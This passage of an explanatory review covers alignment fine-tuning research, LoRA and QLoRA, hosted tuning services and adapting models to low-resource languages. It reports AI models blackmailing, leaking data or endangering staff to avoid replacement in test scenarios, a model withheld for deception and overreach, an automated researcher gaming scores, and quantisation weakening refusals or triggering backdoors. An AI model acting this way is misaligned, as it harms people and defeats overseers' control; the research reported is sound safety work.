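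| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios close to the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The first two training sets both show an agent declining to misbehave, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the answers. Dataset size doesn't explain the drop, since the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

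More surprisingly, training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it never practises acting as an agent. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude discusses the considerations but leaves the choice of threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

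Most of the effect depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote its answers. Claude first wrote a user's question based on part of the constitution, improved the question, and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reviewed the whole conversation with the relevant passage in view and rewrote the answer. Skipping the improvement to the question raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The advice format evidently did little by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting too, so the gain didn't come from imitating a stronger model. The rewrite resembles the self-revision stage of Constitutional AI. It changes many things about an answer at once, so the ablation can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of, say,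 greater care or tact.

Training on scenarios similar to the test also made misalignment harder to detect, because it lowered the honeypot scores without a matching improvement in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The advice data gave the best overall result on the audit.

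### The constitution, stories and reinforcement learning

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues applied SDF to a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it on generic chats. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. About 12,000 of them showed a character setting boundaries or handling self-criticism, on the theory that a model's picture of a persona is partly based on human psychology. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect. The blackmail rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

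The two experiments used different starting models and tests, so the gap between the 19% here and the 1% from advice data doesn't by itself show that advice data works better. Anthropic now combines the methods.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would survive later training by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, one trained without constitutional documents and three with them. The versions trained with documents kept their advantage, and the two kinds of training strengthened each other's effects. In a related experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the chats used in reinforcement learning produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypots, even though the model never needed the tools.

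This is encouraging but limited evidence of durability, because the reinforcement learning in the main experiment rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also promoted. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Model spec midtraining and deliberative alignment

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested more directly whether documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a developer's written description of intended behaviour. The method trains a pretrained model on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes the model on conversations that follow the spec.

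In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data was identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

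In a higher-stakes test, Li and colleagues had two Qwen models act as a company's email agent. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. They compared their method with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. In deliberative alignment, a model sees the relevant safety rules and reasons about them in writing before it answers. Developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune on the reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted. A second stage uses reinforcement learning with a judge model that has access to the rules.

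| Model | Misaligned actions before | Deliberative alignment (supervised stage only) | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Using the documents or the fine-tuning alone was much less effective than combining them. The combination also outperformed deliberative alignment when the fine-tuning data used in the combination contained no written reasoning. This could be useful for safety, since developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of problems and may prefer not to train that reasoning to look good.

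The comparison slightly favors midtraining. Li and colleagues reproduced only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, and with enough examples (they tested up to 80,000) its results on Qwen3-32B caught up with midtraining's, with both near zero. Midtraining reached a given level with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples, but only after training on 41 million tokens of documents. They had also written the spec specifically to address self-preservation and the protection of goals, the motives that the test provokes, so the model had already been trained on the subject even though the situation was new.

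They also compared three ways of writing a spec. One version stated five rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. With only the five rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding subrules lowered this to 12%, and adding reasons lowered it to 2%. This comparison isolates the effect of explanations better than the rewriting ablation does, because the core rules and the amount of training data stayed the same.

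### Having Claude search for the method

People found all of these recipes by trying variations. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that automated safety fine-tuning for problems such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling the truth. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then went further by having Claude Opus 4.8 look for the training methods itself.

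The experiment covered ten kinds of failure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed methods, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU, and saw the scores. They could build on one another's results for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from Claude or another frontier model. The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. It was averaged across benchmarks so that failure on any one brought the total to zero.

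The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On benchmarks Claude had never seen, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

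Claude mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of its methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. These methods teach behavior more than principles, and they work well on failures that someone can measure. They also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability because its samples were too small to detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points.

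Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in 60 hours. The best dataset, with about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap, while the released model closed 72%. By comparison, the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about 300,000 preference pairs.

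This result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's training. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, so the examples may have brought out behaviour that was partly there. Sonnet 5 was also selecting for the score on the same type of automated audit that produced the 65%, so this audit was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues say they did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that their approach needs failures someone already knows how to measure. They caught Claude cheating in 2.4% of attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on research tasks without clear criteria, automation could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if the AI isn't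 trying to deceive anyone.

### Do the values carry over?

The held-out tests differ greatly in difficulty. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues held out more text-adventure games from a collection they had already used. For prompt injection, they moved from text puzzles to an agent with tools, a much bigger step. They also used Petri, a program in which one model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri can find failures that no fixed benchmark covers. But Claude models filled both roles in this study, and they may share blind spots with the Claude models that designed the training.

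A model might also learn to recite its principles without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, and they infer that the models partly internalised it. But training on more documents could improve all three separately, so the correlation is weak evidence of internalisation. They also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

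In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of a model endorsing rules it usually didn't follow. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following the rules of an invented charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

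They also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised adherence to those clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. Another Gemma model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

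These results come from an invented game, mostly with one run per condition, and Anthropic's documents may well be better than the ones used here. The charter is also largely a procedure for ranking crews, so it is a hard test for a method that relies on explanation. Still, 2% of examples rewarding the wrong motive was enough here, and real training data is unlikely to be free of such examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens from the *Alignment Pretraining* dataset, in which fictional AIs choose well, and a second copy on stories in which they choose badly. After training in reasoning, the two copies still differed on questions close to the stories, but not consistently in realistic chats or agentic tasks. On one benchmark of concern for human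 well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better. The documents contained no spec, and the models received no safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that document training worked much worse without later safety training, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. Another possible source of broad improvement is reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, from which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report gains well outside the training domains in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*.

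Even when values do carry over, the effects are hard to predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how the models' adherence to the others changed. These changes barely correlated with the similarity of the values' written descriptions (0.05), but correlated better with the similarity of the models' internal activations while applying the values (0.45). People who draft a constitution therefore can't judge from its wording alone how training on one passage will affect adherence to the others.

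Some failures still appear only in a finished model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release, and that a leading developer can still train a model that fails them. It is evidence against a particular training method only if that method can be tied to the failure. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Claude Opus 4.5 took no misaligned actions in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues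 say their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

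## Low-cost fine-tuning and who can use it

Companies with very large computing budgets did much of the training described so far. A hospital may own only one or two suitable processors. Its main obstacle is memory, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

### Why full fine-tuning needs so much memory

An 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 8B usually stores each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so the weights take up 16 GB. Running the model on short texts needs little more memory than that. Training also needs a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction in which to adjust it, and the gradients add another 16 GB. The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each update using two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At 4 bytes each, these averages add 64 GB. Most training software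 also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which adds 32 GB, because many updates are so small that they would be lost to rounding in 16 bits.

The total is 128 GB, not counting the intermediate results that training stores for each batch of text. An A100, a common data-centre processor, has at most 80 GB of memory. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

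### Low-rank adapters

Only the weights in training need gradients and optimizer state. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the 2021 method behind low-rank adapters, replaces a weight matrix W with the following and trains only B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an n × n matrix, B is n × r and A is r × n. The developer chooses a small rank r, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

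A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.78% of the original count. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096 and can change every entry of W, but only in a restricted pattern. A rank-1 adapter measures how much of one direction is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of one direction to the output. A rank-16 adapter does this with sixteen pairs of directions.

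With rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million trainable parameters. Their gradients, optimizer state and copies fit in 0.7 GB. The finished adapter takes up about 84 MB, compared with 16 GB for a fully tuned model. The hospital could keep one adapter for letters and another for Somali, and one server could apply either to the same copy of the base model.

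LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For an N by N matrix W, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to calculate the output, another N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and another N² to calculate the gradient of W. LoRA skips the last step and adds about 6Nr multiplications for an adapter of rank r. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

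### Quantisation and QLoRA

With LoRA, frozen weights take up nearly all the remaining memory. Quantisation reduces this memory by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. In one common scheme, the software divides the weights into groups of 64, spaces 16 values evenly across each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest one. If a group runs from −0.15 to 0.15, the allowed values are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.03. Recording each group's range adds half a bit per weight, so 8 billion weights at 4.5 bits each take 4.5 GB.

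Rounded weights are hard to train because a typical update is far smaller than the gap between neighboring allowed values. QLoRA, a method from 2023, keeps the rounded 4-bit weights frozen and trains an ordinary adapter on top in higher precision. The software converts the frozen weights to 16 bits when it needs them for arithmetic.

| Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
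|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Adapter's weights | – | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Optimizer's running averages | 64 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 32-bit copy of whatever is in training | 32 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 5.2 GB |

These totals exclude the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the texts. Even so, QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a good gaming graphics card.

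### What rounding does to refusals

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes well and assume that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 45 quantised builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten builds, the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points, even though a standard measure of text quality either rose, or fell by little more than 2 points at most. The largest drop in refusals was in a 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the ten builds were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The other three had only 2 or 3 bits per weight.

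Quantization can make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant when the experimenter supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Its 4-bit copy went on to produce harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

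Kaya then added artificial errors, as large as the real rounding errors, to the original weights. Shuffled and random errors raised refusals in some cases and lowered them in others, with an average change close to zero. Scaling up the real error strengthened its effect, and flipping its sign appeared to reverse it. The effect on refusals therefore depends on the pattern of rounding as well as how much precision is lost. At half its real size, the error lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points but barely changed the probabilities it gave to ordinary text, so a general quality check could easily miss the shift.

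This helps explain why audits disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two audits used different prompts and software, and their builds had different rounding errors. Both found little change in 8-bit builds, which would take 8.5 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also found little net change in refusals with Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format. But Kadadekar's checks rejected one of six Q4_K_M builds, so anyone who compresses a model should compare that build's refusals with the original's. Neither study trained adapters on the compressed models, and QLoRA might reduce these shifts or leave them in place. Quantisation can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove, and attackers can design a model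 that misbehaves only after someone quantises it.

### When an adapter is enough

Training 0.5% of a model's parameters is unlikely to always work as well as training all of them. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For every combination, the company tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. This mattered because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that it works poorly.

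On datasets for instruction following and reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. Their loss kept falling, but each further step reduced it by less.

For supervised training, the *LoRA Primer* suggests having at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. This very rough rule has some basis in information theory. Earlier experiments indicate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. Five thousand discharge letters of 400 tokens each contain 2 million tokens, so an adapter with 42 million parameters is more than large enough. A billion tokens of Somali text would be too many even for a rank-256 adapter, which has about 0.7 billion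 parameters. LoRA could still learn from that text, but less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

Where the adapters go also matters. The original LoRA paper recommended putting them on the attention matrices alone. Thinking Machines found that this worked worse than putting them on the feed-forward blocks, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion for attention and 0.24 billion for feed-forward). Using both didn't improve on feed-forward adapters alone. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help, though both methods did best with small batches.

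Reinforcement learning turned out to need very little capacity. On mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little new information about reward each update carries. In its simplest form, an update is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own answer, multiplied by a number for how much better than average that answer scored. The model's weights and its answer already determine the gradient, so anything new about which answers deserve reward has to come through that number. If the number only distinguishes success from failure, it carries at most one bit.

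One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provide at most 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training. This argument applies to methods that give one reward at the end of each answer, and would not hold for methods that also train the model to predict its surroundings. The experiments are stronger evidence than the bit count, which cannot by itself show that an adapter can express the right change.

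The company's tuning service offers only LoRA, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that a team at Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, independently reproduced the result.

### Equal scores, different weights

Two tuned models can do equally well on the new task and still differ in what they have forgotten. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, later a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, looked for such differences in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms:

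W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of direction v is present in the input and adds σ times that amount along direction u. The terms with the largest σ influence the output most. Full fine-tuning adjusted the largest terms slightly and left their directions almost unchanged. LoRA often added large terms with directions unlike any in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions, which they define as directions whose cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

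After training on a single task, LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both had learned the task equally well. Among the LoRA models, though, those with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and 0.59 for Llama 2 7B. To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, shrinking them to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar size instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, at least in the models they examined.

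The order reversed when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Every task added its own intruder dimensions. The LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully tuned one, and those with the lowest ranks lost the most. So a hospital that wants to update its letter style every year would do better to train a new adapter on the original base model each time than to keep merging adapters into the same model. It should also keep the Somali adapter separate, unless tests show that a merged version still does both jobs.

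The two studies' findings are compatible, because Thinking Machines measured how well models learned the new material and not what they forgot, but their practical advice differs. Thinking Machines recommends a learning rate for LoRA ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found that higher rates produced more intruder dimensions, and that at high enough rates LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines also kept α at 32 for every rank, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend α = 2r, which gives 32 at rank 16 but 512 at rank 256. Someone who picks settings only by the score on the new task could end up with a model that has forgotten more than necessary.

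### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

Low-cost fine-tuning methods only help people who can access a model's weights. With a closed model, customers can only upload examples for the provider to train on, and only while the provider offers that service. OpenAI is ending its self-serve version in three steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs.

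Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. Several popular ones, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs, along with every tuned version of them. OpenAI announced those shutdowns three months ahead and recommends replacing the models with a GPT-6 model, which customers won't be able to tune through the self-serve platform. They can still change its instructions or give it documents to search.

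### Renting the training of open-weight models

OpenAI has also released open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, which anyone can tune elsewhere. Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma 4 and several Chinese families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are open-weight too. Until recently, tuning the larger models meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding processors and debugging failed runs, as Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes. The company's Tinker service handles that work. Customers write the training procedure and supply the data, and Tinker runs the training on shared machines. Many customers can share one copy of a base model because each trains only an adapter.

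Tinker charges by the token. Huynh lists these training prices from 17 July 2026:

| Base model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.74 | $37 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $1.18 | $59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $4.10 | $205 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $6.60 | $330 |

The 35-billion-parameter model costs less than the 27-billion one because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token (3 billion in this case). Three passes over the hospital's letters would use about 6 million tokens and cost less than $3 on the smallest model. Having clinicians check the letters and remove patients' details would cost far more. Reinforcement learning costs more than the table shows because Tinker also charges for the answers the model generates during training.

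Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out processors and competes with Tinker. He calculates that a rented A100 processor could train an 8-billion-parameter model for about $0.09 per million tokens, roughly a fifth of Tinker's price. He assumes working code and a processor that is always busy. He estimates that Tinker is usually cheaper for anyone who would keep a rented processor busy less than 40 to 50% of the time.

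In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own open-weight model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. The company says the model isn't the strongest available and presents it as a good base for customising. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes the release as a bet that businesses care more about being able to customise a model than about having the most capable one.

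The weights are free to download, but few organisations can run them. At 16 bits per weight they need nearly 2 TB, the memory of 25 A100s. At 4.5 bits they still need about 550 GB, because all the experts have to be available even though each token uses only a few. For most users, a hosted service is the realistic way to tune a model of this size.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) restricts the use of Inkling's weights and any modified version. It forbids removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, and it forbids automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including decisions about healthcare. The hospital could use a tuned Inkling to draft letters, but not to automate decisions about who gets treatment.

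Such terms are hard to enforce once people have their own copies. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concedes that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, because users can train them away. It proposes hosted tuning as a stage between selling access to a model and releasing its weights. Customers can use their own data and training methods, while the provider can monitor their use and cut off anyone who misuses the service. The company followed this order with a later model in November 2026. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could tune the model on Tinker immediately but could not download the results, and the company planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety tests.

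### When a provider retires the base model

An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, because a different base model represents the same text in different directions and its matrices may have different dimensions. When a provider shuts down a closed base model, a customer keeps the training examples and any tests but loses the tuned behaviour. The customer then has to train another model, if some provider still allows it, or try to get the same results from prompts. Either way, someone has to repeat the checks for forgetting, refusals and harmful answers. OpenAI says it may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

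Hosted services for open-weight models retire their base models too. Huynh reports that in June 2026 Tinker dropped every model it had launched with eight months earlier, including the Llama 3 family. But Tinker lets customers download their adapters in a standard format, and the original weights remain available elsewhere. A hospital that has saved both can keep running its letter writer on its own machines or another company's, though it can no longer retrain that model on Tinker. To retrain it elsewhere, the hospital would have to rewrite any training code that depends on Tinker's own commands.

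## Adapting models to languages and users they serve badly

The hospital's trouble with Somali starts in the training data. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use to train models, is in only twenty. In Malawi, fewer than 4% of people speak English, and most daily conversation is in Chichewa and other local languages that models handle badly.

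*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages by how many words each has in a large cleaned web corpus. It calls a language "low-resource" if it has between 5 million and 2 billion words, and "extreme-low-resource" if it has fewer. High-resource languages have more than 100 billion. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Icelandic has a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, with millions of speakers, has very little.

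### The cost in extra tokens

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists mostly of pieces of text that were common in the corpus used to build it. Words in a language that was rare in that corpus break into more pieces, and sometimes a single character takes several tokens. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Armenian word takes an average of 4.15 tokens with Gemma 4's tokenizer, 5.31 with Qwen3.5's and 12.2 with Llama 3.1's, but 1.48 with the paper's own tokenizer, built for Armenian.

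Besides raising the price, the extra tokens leave less room in the context window. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English, so a 128,000-token window of Bengali holds only as much as 82,000 tokens would in English. Yoruba needs 2.37 times as many tokens as English, even though it uses the Latin alphabet.

Extra tokens don't seem to be the main reason for bad answers, though. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found no significant correlation between the number of tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages, and attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to the amount of training text. A sample of 15 languages can rule out only a strong link. Newer tokenizers have reduced the number of extra tokens. African languages needed 3.31 times as many tokens as English with an older tokenizer, and need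 2.38 times as many with Gemma 4's.

Adding tokens to a trained model can be difficult. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, gave single tokens to characters that had needed several, and found that Llama 3.2 1B's final internal vectors often stayed similar. But when Arakelyan and colleagues added 8,000 Armenian tokens to a small Gemma model and trained it on 2 billion tokens, it predicted Armenian text worse than before this training. The same training with the original tokenizer improved its predictions. The model has to learn a vector for every new token, and 2 billion tokens were apparently too few.

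### From a general model to a Chichewa model

Zamir and colleagues used BYOL ("Bring Your Own Language"), a recipe from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, to build models for Chichewa and for Māori, an Indigenous language of New Zealand. To choose a base model, they first had several candidates translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. Gemma 3 did far better than Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. Among translation systems, Microsoft's own Azure Translator scored best on the same test.

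The next stage was continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on text in the new language. There was little Chichewa text on the web and much of it was messy, so they had GPT-5 rewrite it for clarity and remove toxic material. They added English educational text, to protect the model's English, and a machine translation of such text into Chichewa. The final mixture had equal parts of all three and came to 433 million tokens. They tested each addition on the version with 4 billion parameters:

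| Text used for continued pretraining | Average Chichewa score | Average English score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma 3) | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| The same text, rewritten | 49.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewritten text and English | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| Rewritten text, English and translated English | 51.8 | 65.3 |

Raw web text accounts for three-quarters of the improvement. The translated text added another 2 points, but it also enlarged the corpus, so the quantity of text may matter as much as its content.

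Low-rank adapters scored lower on Chichewa than training all the weights did. Full training reached 51.8, compared with 49.6 for an adapter of rank 512 and 43.6 for one of rank 64.

Zamir and colleagues then instruction-tuned the model on about 720,000 examples, roughly half of them in English. Only 688 were originally written in Chichewa, and nearly all the other Chichewa examples were machine-translated. The resulting model was good at Chichewa but had become worse at many other languages, so they averaged its weights with those of Gemma's own instruction-tuned version, using 60% of the new model and 40% of Gemma. This restored its ability in nearly all of those languages and kept most of its ability in Chichewa.

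The merged 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9 on the Chichewa benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size and 49.9 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The 12-billion-parameter version rose from 44.5 to 55.5. Results for Māori were similar.

The comparison with the 27-billion-parameter model is less impressive than it looks. Azure Translator translated most of the benchmarks from English into Chichewa and also produced much of the training text, so the new model may have an advantage with that translator's Chichewa. On general-knowledge questions translated by professionals, the larger Gemma scored 62.6 and the new model 53.6. The larger Gemma also won 53% of direct comparisons on a reading task, judged by GPT-5. The improvement over the original small model is solid, however. Accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test translated by people, rose from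 29% to 55%.

Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, had too little text for these methods. Zamir and colleagues instead trained a translation system, largely on 1.3 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, and used it to translate for existing models. GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 14.6 percentage points higher when it received them in English translation than in Inuktitut. The test only required translation into English, but a real user also needs the answer in Inuktitut, and the system's score was about half as high in that direction (16 against 33 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation). Many languages with little text are mainly spoken, so their speakers may need speech recognition before any of these methods can help them.

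### Better predictions, worse comprehension

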